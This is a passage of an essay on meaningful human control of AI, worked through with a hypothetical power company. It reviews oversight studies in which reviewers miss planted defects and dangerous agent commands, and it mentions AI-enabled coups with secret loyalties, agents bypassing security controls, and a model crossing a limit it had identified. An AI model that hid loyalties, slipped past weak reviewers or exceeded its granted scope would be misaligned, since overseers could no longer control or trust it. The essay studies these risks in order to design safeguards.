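- The people and the system work from compatible pictures of the task. If the planner treats a field as available because nobody has built on it, while the engineers use "available" to mean that the owner will sell, they will misread its plans.
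- People's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system. A junior planner who can't reject a project should not have to answer for it.
- Clear links connect the system's actions to people who know that they are responsible. For each order of steel, the company should be able to find the person whose decision allowed it.

The third property rules out some common arrangements, such as giving an employee the right to stop the system but only four minutes to review each project, or plenty of time but no right to stop anything. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight, covers only part of this list.

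Engineers also need to know which reasons the system should respond to, since a single action usually serves several. In *Meaningful Human Control as Reason-Responsiveness* (2020), Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio order reasons by how close they are to the action. In their example, a car steers right because the driver intends to leave the motorway. She wants to go home because she plans to go to bed early and do well at work the next day. Her intention to leave the motorway is the most "proximal" reason, and her more general plans are more "distal".

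At the electricity company, the project manager's intention to order steel today is proximal. The directors' plan to finish the line in six years and the regulator's aim of reliable supply are further away. Suppose the manager orders the steel before the permit arrives, though the directors had planned to wait. Software that obeys him responds to the nearest reason and frustrates a more important one. If it always followed the general aim, it might ignore a manager who had a good reason to stop work that morning. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale helps describe such conflicts, but someone still has to decide which reason should prevail.

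Calvert describes later work that added the automated car and its surroundings to the scale, and a model that scores how much control each person has over the car. In a separate design approach, vehicle designers, regulators and society can also exert control from a distance. He found that work on meaningful human control is most advanced in defence, driving and healthcare, and less advanced in fields such as energy and manufacturing, so a power company would have to do much of this work itself.

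### Whose reasons count

The definition of tracking requires only that the reasons belong to human beings, who may be operators, designers or legislators. For self-driving cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven put the traffic rules set by a public authority ahead of a driver's personal interpretation of them. This is convincing because societies have already agreed on who makes traffic rules.

People have no such agreement about what a displaced household's loss is worth. In the earlier example, the line is the better choice if each household's loss is valued at $100,000 a year, and the gas plant is better at $300,000. If the company's owners hold the lower value and the residents hold the higher one, no choice between the two candidates can respond to both groups. The system could use the average, $200,000, but the candidates would then be tied, and somebody would have had to decide that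 owners and residents should count equally.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people may agree on the tracking condition and still dispute whether a system meets it, because they disagree about which norms and values the system should follow. One sensible answer is that it should follow those produced by a lawful and fair procedure, but then we have to know who has legitimate authority before we can tell whether the system is under the right control.

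### Actual motives and good reasons

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp has pointed out a further ambiguity in the word "reason". It can mean a motivating reason, which moves somebody to act, or a normative reason, a fact that counts in favour of acting. A woman who takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

Suppose that the chief planner wants the line to cross a field because she believes nobody lives there, but a family has moved into the farmhouse. A system that tracks her motivating reasons will route the line across the field, while one that tracks her normative reasons will stop, because the family's presence counts against the route whether or not she knows about it.

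Veluwenkamp argues that the account needs normative reasons, because the theory of responsibility behind it does. A person with an irresistible addiction acts on a motivating reason, the desire for the drug, but she cannot act on her good reasons to stop. If acting on a motive were enough for control, the theory could not explain why addiction might excuse her.

He then argues that this reading conflicts with some moral theories. Many forms of consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, hold that everyone has the same basic reasons. If suffering is bad, the engineer, the director and a passer-by all have a reason to prevent it. Suppose the planning system ignores the suffering of 50 displaced families. It has failed to track a reason that all these people share, so the failure can't help us work out which of them is responsible. A defender of the account could use tracing to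 identify who is responsible, and tracking only to judge how the system behaves. But tracking would then contribute less to the theory of responsibility than its supporters claim.

The normative reading also weakens the idea of control. Under this reading, a system could detect what the directors have good reason to do and do it, whatever they say. It might build an excellent grid, but we would hardly say that the directors controlled it. For them to be in control, the system should check their facts and question their mistakes, but it must also comply if they hear its objection and still say no.

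### When reasons leave the choice open

Even if everyone agrees whose reasons count, those reasons may not favor a single action. The line and the gas plant are equal at $200,000 per household, but exact ties are rare. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that many more pairs of options are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. She calls such options "on a par".

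Her argument considers what happens after a small improvement. If the line and the plant were exactly equal, saving customers another $1 million a year through the line would make it better. A director who had thought carefully might find the choice just as hard as before, which suggests that the two were never equal. (A sceptic could say that she was simply unsure which was better.)

This is a problem for tracking, because a system could choose either candidate and still respond to every relevant reason. Its choice would then depend on something else, such as a default setting or the order in which it considered the candidates. That hardly matters for one decision, but a vendor's default can settle the same choice for many companies at once. The relevant reasons can leave a lot undecided, as the gap between Lee and colleagues' designs and the national plans suggests.

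Control does not require a person's reasons to settle everything, as a defender might point out. Someone with equally good reasons to buy either of two coats still controls which one she buys, because she makes the choice herself. If software chooses for her, her reasons explain why she got a coat but not why she got that one.

The company could have the system report when a choice is open and leave that choice to somebody entitled to make it. The system would report that the line is better below $200,000 per household and the plant is better above that, instead of picking one. This would work well for a few large projects, but the company would have to let defaults settle most of the thousands of small choices, such as the exact position of each tower. Whoever set those defaults would need to check whether they added up to something important.

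### The responsibility gap

*The Responsibility Gap* (2004), by Andreas Matthias, describes the problem that tracing is supposed to solve. We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can know how it will behave and can control it. But a machine that learns while in use may acquire behaviour that nobody programmed or could have predicted. Matthias argues that people then have too little control over the machine to be blamed fairly.

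Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend tracing to prevent such gaps, not only to find someone to blame afterwards. Tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. If the electricity company can't find such a person for its planning system, it should not use the system for that task.

Whether this closes the gap depends on how much the person has to understand. A reasonable standard is that she knows what kinds of mistake the system makes, roughly how often, and how to stop it. If she had to foresee everything the system might learn, nobody would qualify, and the company could never use a system that learns. But almost any director knows that the system sometimes makes mistakes, so if that were enough, tracing would do little more than name somebody to blame. The person who tosses a coin can answer for the result partly because she knows the odds. A company that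 doesn't know the odds of its system making a mistake has less control over the result, although we can still blame it for using the system before finding out.

Companies may prefer the loose standard. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. If the electricity company appointed a "responsible officer" who could not halt an order, the appointment would protect the board and the vendor from blame without protecting the farmers.

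Some philosophers doubt that the gap exists. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard argues that our ordinary ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with new technology. The disagreement is partly about what "responsibility" covers. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes blame for wrongdoing, the duty to explain oneself to others, the duty of officials to answer to the public, and the active duty to prevent harm.

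Suppose the system puts a substation in the wrong place and a farmer's field floods. The farmer may care less about blame than about being paid and getting a drain built. The law can make the company compensate her without proof that anyone was at fault. But the company could pay without finding out what went wrong or giving anyone the job of preventing the next flood. Tracing is most useful for these two tasks, because it requires the company to choose and train someone to do them before the system starts work.

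### Control by an unaccountable owner

Imagine one man owns the electricity company and resents a valley whose residents opposed his last project. He tells the company's autonomous system to send new lines through the valley whenever it can. The system does what he wants and adjusts when he changes his mind. He understands the system well and knows the residents will hold him responsible, but he does not fear them because they cannot remove him or appeal his decisions.

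On the original account, this system can be under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept a similar conclusion about a commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack. The weapon does not respond to important moral reasons, but it does respond to the commander's wrong reasons, and she is clearly to blame. They hold that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

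On Veluwenkamp's reading, the answer would be different, because spite is not a good reason to ruin somebody's farm. But suppose the owner picks the best route for the best reasons, and the residents still have no vote, no appeal and no way to remove him. The system then tracks normative reasons, and its actions trace back to a person who understands it. The residents can still ask, as Estlund does, what makes him boss. Control therefore does not make a decision legitimate on either reading.

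Better control of AI systems may make an unaccountable owner more dangerous. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize power. People who want to take over a country have always needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could replace those soldiers and officials and were loyal to one leader would remove this obstacle. Davidson and colleagues also warn that developers could build secret loyalties into a system, and that a few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

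The argument depends on predictions about future AI and concerns states and armies. The owner of a power company has far less power than a state, and he still has to deal with courts and regulators. But he too depends on people who may refuse to help him. A surveyor might resign rather than work in the valley, and a clerk might send the owner's instructions to a newspaper. If software that always followed his wishes did their work, he would have fewer people to persuade.

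Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against using AI to seize power, technical measures to enforce them, audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the most capable systems. Some of these measures would make a system less responsive to its owner. If the law forbade targeting the valley and the planner therefore refused its owner's instruction to do so, it would be following the legislature's reasons instead of the owner's. The owner might call this a loss of human control, while the residents might say that control had passed to the right people.

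Supporters of meaningful human control can reply that legitimate authority needs it too. Suppose a regulator lawfully orders the company to stop building the line, but the contracting software keeps buying steel because nobody knows how to halt it. The regulator's right to decide does not help the farmers while the towers are still going up. This is a good reason to treat control as necessary, at least when a system can act on its own decisions. But a stop command that lets the company obey the regulator would also let the owner halt a line that the regulator had lawfully ordered him to build. The company therefore needs rules about who may use the command, as well as engineers who can make it work.

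## Whether human control works in practice

Suppose the electricity company has one engineer approve everything its planning system proposes, including each order of steel and the position of each tower. If she receives 400 proposals in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. Suppose also that 2% of them are wrong, that she catches half of those, and that she rejects 5% of the sound ones. She then stops 4 of the day's 8 errors and rejects about 20 sound proposals. Leaving her salary aside, her review saves the company money only if a wrong approval costs more than about five times as much as a wrong rejection.

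More generally, write *q* for the share of proposals that are wrong, *d* for the share of wrong ones she catches and *f* for the share of sound ones she rejects. Review pays if the cost of a wrong approval, divided by the cost of a wrong rejection, is more than

(1 − *q*)*f* / *qd*.

If an upgrade cuts the system's error rate from 2% to 0.5%, this figure rises from 5 to 20, because she still rejects about 20 good proposals a day but has only 2 errors to find.

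Review of routine steel orders may therefore not be worth the effort. But a badly chosen transmission line could easily cost more than five times as much as a short delay to a good one, especially if "reject" only means a second look by a colleague. The arithmetic supports human review of large projects, as long as reviewers catch about half of the errors.

### People working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of the earlier evidence. It combined 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

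The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, and when the AI did, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. In one set of experiments, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people who saw the AI's advice. With photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they analysed, so the results are directly relevant to whether people should have that authority.

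Most of those systems predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier one. Again, people working with AI outperformed people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The shortfall is less certain, since only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

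If the electricity company's system were better than its engineers at the whole decision, letting them overrule it would probably make the average decision worse. If the engineers were better, the system's advice would probably help them. Nobody has shown which is better at decisions about power lines, and the answer may differ between parts of the task. For example, the system may forecast costs better while the engineers know more about the land. In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments might explain this.

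### Automation bias

One reason for the shortfall is automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some students had a computer aid that alerted them to most events but missed a few. The instruments showed both groups the same information, but students without the aid responded to 97% of the events the aid missed, while students with it responded to only 59%.

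The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when doing so took more effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Similarly, an engineer who can approve a proposed route with one click but has to write a page to reject it may let more mistakes through.

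It is less clear how far expertise protects people from automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with the bias and four without. All four without it had tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas many of the others had paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake. But Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a large effect among 27 radiologists doing their usual job, reading mammograms, when given suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced classified about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but still fell from 82% to 46%.

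### Supervising AI agents

Someone who supervises an AI agent has to follow a series of actions as well as judge a result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 planted defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed.

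Most of them had tried to check the work:

| What happened | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| The participant did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| The checks addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The checks produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it this way | 26 |

Two more participants fixed a defect without going through all of these steps. Many of the rest had only rerun the example provided or asked the agent to check its own code. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. Programming skill seems to have mattered more than familiarity with AI agents, though the advanced and beginner groups had only 13 people combined.

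The electricity company's approval step looks more like a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask its user's permission before many actions. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work with it and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

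Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because it was about to make the automated check the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic does not give the share of safe commands that the check blocked in this experiment, so nobody can work out whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Still, at a catch rate of 13.6%, the engineer with 400 proposals would stop about one error a day, and a wrong approval would have to do 18 times as much harm as a wrong rejection for the review to be worthwhile.

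Better displays have not solved the problem so far. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets, and in ten of twelve attempts the participant left a wrong answer uncorrected. The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. With groups this small, the studies could easily have missed a modest improvement.

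High approval rates can also have causes other than trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners clicked through familiar requests and skipped reviews when they were short of time. A company that took its engineers' approvals as evidence of satisfaction with the system might remove a check when the engineers had approved requests because they were tired.

People can supervise an agent without approving every step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code let more actions through automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned what to watch for. This approach only works if users can notice problems. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 experienced users for *Babysitting AI Agents*, and those users expected the most serious failures, such as an agent bypassing a security control,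 to be among the hardest to notice. They were giving opinions about described scenarios, so their answers don't measure what users actually notice.

Supervision may also get worse with time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who hand work to machines lose the skills and attention they need to oversee those machines. Athey, Bryan and Gans found, without assuming any loss of skill, that a planner works less hard as the AI improves. An engineer who designed lines for twenty years may be an excellent reviewer, but the company would need a way to train her successor, who may never have designed one.

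### How much of this applies to infrastructure planning

None of these experiments observed a board or regulator reviewing an AI's plan for a power line. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues more broadly that most research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. The experiments' results apply better to some of the electricity company's decisions than to others. To tell which, it helps to consider two properties that *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses to classify tasks: how easily someone can verify the result and how easily someone can undo it.

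| | Approving a coding agent's actions | Ordering steel, placing towers | Choosing the line or the gas plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per reviewer | Dozens or hundreds a day | Hundreds a day | A few in a career |
| Time for each | Seconds or minutes | About a minute | Months |
| Checking the result | Often possible with a test | Possible for price and quantity | Possible for cost after some years, perhaps never for the choice itself |
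| Undoing it | Often possible | Possible at a price | Very hard once the towers stand |

The findings on fatigue apply quite directly to steel orders and tower positions. They apply much less to the choice between the line and the plant, because the board makes that choice once and can hire specialists to spend months on it. Participants in the programming study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the planted defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A board has far more time than that, though extra time does not guarantee a better review.

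In other respects, the board has a harder job than the programmers did. A flood risk that the system underestimated is like a defect that passes the tests, because the plan looks complete and nothing fails until the river rises. The board also gets little chance to learn. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain some of the increase. A director who approves a line this year will wait many years for comparable results and may have left the company by then.

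### Green on oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some emphasise that officials may depart from an algorithm's output, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green finds that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. The policies nevertheless make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed or controversial systems, because an agency can tell anyone who objects that a person has the final say.

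COMPAS is a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Eric Loomis objected that a Wisconsin judge had used his COMPAS score at sentencing although the program's maker kept its method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using such scores, partly because they were free to disagree with them, but required written warnings about the scores' limitations. The court had no evidence that judges who had read a warning could tell a bad score from a good one.

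Green argues that having a human reviewer cannot justify using a system that would otherwise be unacceptable. If the electricity company's system routinely undervalued farms, for example, the company should correct the valuations before asking an engineer to look out for low ones. A reviewer who catches half of the errors in billion-dollar projects is still worth employing, and one who catches few may be too if the errors are expensive enough.

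### The moral crumple zone

Human review also affects who takes the blame when a system fails. Elish calls an operator who takes that blame a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the operator protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, made fatal mistakes. Elish argues that accounts of the crash concentrated on those mistakes and paid too little attention to the automation that had left the pilots unprepared.

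In a more recent case, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over if the car made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone. It also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for not doing enough to counter the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

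Vasquez had more control than some people in crumple zones, since she could have watched the road and braked, so blaming her was not entirely unfair. But her inattention was also a predictable result of the job, and Uber was much better placed than she was to redesign it. The engineer with 72 seconds per proposal has even less control over the outcome. If a tower she approved floods a farm, the form will have her signature on it, but not the signatures of the people who decided how many proposals she had to review.

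### Institutions in place of lone reviewers

Green proposes moving oversight from individual officials to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that kind of decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and could reject it. Under such a rule, before the electricity company could rely on engineers to approve each tower, it would have to test whether they notice a misplaced one in 72 seconds.

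Such a test can be simple. Airports project images of forbidden items onto X-ray screens during ordinary shifts to see whether screeners notice them. The company could likewise plant 100 flawed proposals over a year, withdraw any the engineers approved, and count how many the engineers caught. If they caught 14, the company would know that its approval step provided very little protection.

An institution can also choose how to combine its reviewers' decisions. Suppose a second engineer checks the same 400 proposals, and her mistakes are independent of the first engineer's. If either engineer can reject a proposal, they stop 6 of the 8 errors but lose about 38 good proposals. If both must object, they lose only one good proposal but stop just 2 errors. The first rule is better when a wrong approval would have serious consequences, and the second when the consequences would be minor. These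 figures don't hold if both engineers read the same summary from the system, because they will tend to miss the same errors.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations train overseers to recognise fatigue, rotate them, and give them work that maintains their skills. These measures are sensible, but Mitchell and colleagues argue for them without testing them on agents. Institutions can also fail. A regulator may lack the staff to examine a justification or may depend on the company's data. Olken found that audits reduced theft from Indonesian road projects, which is encouraging evidence that outside checks can work, although those auditors could dig up the road to check what it was made of.

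### Reviewing rules instead of cases

People could also review a system's rules and let the system apply them. In eight hours, the engineer could study one rule for placing towers instead of spending 72 seconds on each of 400 towers. Some agents already ask for approval of a whole plan rather than each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Anthropic reports that its users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of plans. Plans may simply contain more to object to, but the difference still suggests that people exercise judgment when they have something substantial to review.

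This reply has two weaknesses. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a rule written in advance may not suit later circumstances. For example, a minimum distance between towers and houses might not protect a school that opens after the engineer approved the rule. The system may also depart from what people approved. Of the 6,623 failures that Mittal and colleagues collected from online posts, 11.5% were departures from the expected course of work, such as an agreed plan. People post about failures more than successes, so this is not the rate at which agents deviate, but it shows that approving a plan does not ensure that an agent will follow it.

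Reviewers can partly make up for this by checking a random sample of cases. If the engineer examines 20 of each day's 400 proposals, she has 24 minutes for each. When 2% of proposals are wrong, a day's sample has a 33% chance of including at least one error, and five days' samples have an 87% chance. Once she finds an error, she can trace it to the rule that caused it and correct the rule for every later case, but by then the system will have acted on most of the other errors. Sampling therefore works well for overseeing thousands of cheap, correctable orders but poorly for the few decisions that displace households.

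### Control owed to the people affected

Another defence of human control, independent of accuracy, is that a person who loses her land is owed a decision by someone who can hear her, give reasons and suffer consequences for a careless answer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that, in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A judge could one day be a defendant, and an official who takes a farm could lose her own house to a road, but a program has nothing comparable at stake.

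This principle leads to extra mistakes, which harm people. Suppose the system sets compensation for 1,000 landowners, and giving officials the last word lowers accuracy by four percentage points, as it did with the hotel reviews. Forty more landowners would then receive the wrong amount so that a person could answer for all 1,000 decisions. Human decisions also take longer, and delay causes further harm. Supporters of the principle can reasonably argue that some error and delay is worth accepting, as societies accept both for the sake of jury trials and appeals. But they should say how much, and they should not assume that the forty landowners who receive the wrong amount would agree.

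The principle also does not justify nominal human control. An engineer who spent 72 seconds on a farmer's case cannot explain the decision to her, so the company would pay for human review without giving the farmer the explanation she is owed. For the same money, it could employ people to hear fewer cases properly and make a senior official answerable for the rules that decide the rest.

Where each person's case is separate, the company could let people choose who decides. A landowner could accept the system's price or ask an official to decide the price from scratch. Most of the extra mistakes would then affect people who had chosen a human decision. The company could not offer landowners the same choice about the route, because the line crosses many farms and its route has to be decided as a whole.

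## Granting authority in limited and revocable parts

The electricity company can give its planning system authority over some decisions and keep the rest. It might let the system run the power plants from minute to minute, require a person's approval before the system buys a transformer, and leave the choice of new power lines to people. Each grant of authority can have limits, an end date and somebody who can withdraw it, much as legislatures limit what they delegate to central banks. The hard part is writing terms that will still work once the system has improved and the company depends on it.

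### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have ranked degrees of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a shorter scale for AI agents, with each level named after the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user.

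| Level | User's role | Planning a week of maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The engineer plans the week and asks the system for help with single steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | They plan together and divide the jobs, and she can take over any of the system's |
| 3 | Consultant | The system plans and does the work, and asks for her knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The system asks her only when it is stuck or when an action needs her approval |
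| 5 | Observer | The system does everything, and she can only read its logs or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, because the model, tools and data can be the same in all five rows. A very capable agent can work at level 1, and an agent whose only tool is a calculator can work at level 5 if it runs all day unsupervised. Upgrading the company's system therefore does not raise its level unless somebody decides to raise it.

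Evaluators often confuse capability with authority. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) instead gives an agent two ratings. The capability rating informs how much autonomy an organisation allows the agent but does not determine it.

Feng and colleagues propose a test for an agent's level of autonomy. An evaluator first runs the agent without a user, then adds more and more help until the agent reaches a required score. The least help it needs determines its level. The test is useful, but it can assign the same level to an agent that stops because it cannot continue and one that stops because its developers told it to wait for approval. Changing a setting could quickly make the second agent fully autonomous.

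They also suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may work with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing any of these.

The scale has two limits for the electricity company. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the scale lacks a systematic account of how to move an agent from one level to another. It also describes only the agent's relation to its user. A farmer on the route is not a user, so even a level 1 system, which leaves every choice to the company's engineers, gives her no say. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that people in her position need their own ways to receive notice, contest a decision and obtain a remedy.

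### The terms of a grant

A level also does not specify how much the system may spend, for how long, or who can stop it. Tomašev and colleagues treat delegation as a transfer of authority that must come with responsibility and clear boundaries. Many of their proposals for AI agents resemble the limits companies already put on employees. The electricity company could write eight terms into a grant of authority for routine maintenance.

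| Term | For maintenance orders | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Inspections, repairs and tree-trimming on the existing network | The system treats access to a tool as permission for other work |
| Spending limit | $20,000 an order and $200,000 a day | The system repeats one error until it has cost millions |
| Reversibility | Only work that the company can cancel or put right cheaply | The company finds a mistake when it is too late to correct |
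| Expiry | One year, or any change of model or tools | The authority outlasts the tests that justified it |
| No passing on of extra authority | A contractor's software gets access to one job | A chain of agents acquires powers that nobody granted |
| Published reasons | Each order states the rule and the data behind it | Nobody can find the rule that caused a mistake |
| Right of appeal | A landowner can ask a person to reconsider work on her land before it starts | The company acts on a fact that she knows to be false |
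| Named person able to revoke | The maintenance manager, with a deputy on every shift | Several people see a problem and none of them may stop it |

The company should define scope by an order's effects as well as its type. Suppose the system replaces an old transformer with a much larger one at the spot where the new line would end. The order would be classed as a replacement, but it would make the line cheaper to build. A series of such "repairs" could settle the choice between the line and the gas plant before the board discusses it. In the 2026 tests, a model identified a limit and crossed it anyway, which is a reason to enforce scope in the payment software and not only in the system's instructions.

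Spending limits need a total as well as a maximum for each order. With a maximum of $20,000 per order, a system that places 400 orders a day could commit $8 million a day. With a daily limit of $200,000 and a review every five days, the most it can commit between reviews is $1 million. The company can set the daily limit based on the loss it could bear. But money is a poor measure of some dangers, since a $500 order to work on the wrong cable can kill an electrician.

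Reversibility depends on the details of a job. The company can cancel an inspection for free, and a trimmed branch grows back. Felling an old oak can't be undone, so people should keep the authority to fell old trees. Tomašev and colleagues would let software reassign a failed task automatically if its effects are reversible. If a critical, irreversible task fails, the software should stop the work or bring in a person.

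An expiry date on an agent's authority does little good if orders placed before that date can still be carried out afterward. Shajari proposes recalculating the agent's authority whenever the evidence for it changes, up to a ceiling set by the principal. Each change in authority gets a new version number. Suppose the system orders tree-trimming under version 41, and a fire warning then suspends the use of chainsaws. The authority moves to version 42, and the software that releases the work rejects the old order even though it was valid when placed. Shajari has tested this only in simulated trading, and it would work at the company only if every order had to pass through that final check.

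The ban on delegating extra authority matters because agents increasingly hand work to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues would have each agent pass on only the access that the smaller task requires. This limits the damage from what security engineers call a "confused deputy", an agent that an outsider tricks into misusing its valid access. If the tree contractor's software can see only one job, a forged message to that software exposes only that job. Tomašev and colleagues also propose "liability firebreaks", points in a chain where an agent must accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. Software has no money to pay damages, so in practice its owner would have to accept the liability.

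The company's right to revoke authority also covers only its own systems. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share rules, and open networks with no central authority. The company can shut down its own system at once, but it cannot shut down a steel supplier's agent that is already buying ore for the order unless the contract gives it a way to do so.

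Reasons, appeals and a named person help only if someone has the time and power to act on them, and reviewers often have too little of both. The maintenance manager also should not lose a bonus for stopping work that turns out to be sound.

### Who decides at the electricity company

Four of the company's decisions show how the terms change with the stakes.

| Decision | Who decides | Level |
|---|---|---|
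| Minute-by-minute dispatch | The system, within rules that engineers set | 5 |
| Maintenance orders | The system within its limits, the maintenance manager beyond them | 4 |
| A replacement transformer | The chief engineer, on the system's proposal | 3 |
| A new line across farmland | The board chooses, the regulator authorises, and a public body with the legal power decides on compulsory purchase | 1 |

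The company can give an autonomous system authority over dispatch because no person can compare every plant's costs every five minutes. The company can measure the results almost at once, and the system's next instruction can correct most mistakes. A new instruction cannot correct a blackout, so separate protective equipment should enforce voltage and current limits whatever the system orders. The head of the control room can withdraw the system's authority, and dispatch then returns to a simpler program.

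Maintenance orders are numerous and most errors in them do little harm, so the manager sets the rules, checks a random sample of orders and handles any that landowners contest.

**The transformer.** Suppose a new transformer costs $5 million and takes two years to arrive. If the order is a mistake, the company can resell it at a loss of $1.5 million. If the old one has a 2% chance of failing each month, and a failure would cost $40 million, then delay costs an average of $800,000 a month, or about $27,000 a day. A one-day review by the chief engineer is therefore worth the delay if it has at least a 2% chance of preventing a mistaken order, which seems likely. A month-long committee review would need at least a 53% chance of preventing one to be worth the delay. The chief engineer should therefore make the decision quickly. Meanwhile, the system could reserve a place in the factory's schedule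 with a refundable deposit.

The board has time to study the choice between the line and the gas plant, and the system has no right to settle what a displaced household's loss is worth. Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for work like this, where mistakes are expensive and someone has to answer for them. The engineers would direct the system to search for routes, forecast their costs and report how highly each household's loss must be valued for the gas plant to become the better choice. Once the regulator approves the line, the company could let the system schedule deliveries, but not to farms whose owners are still appealing.

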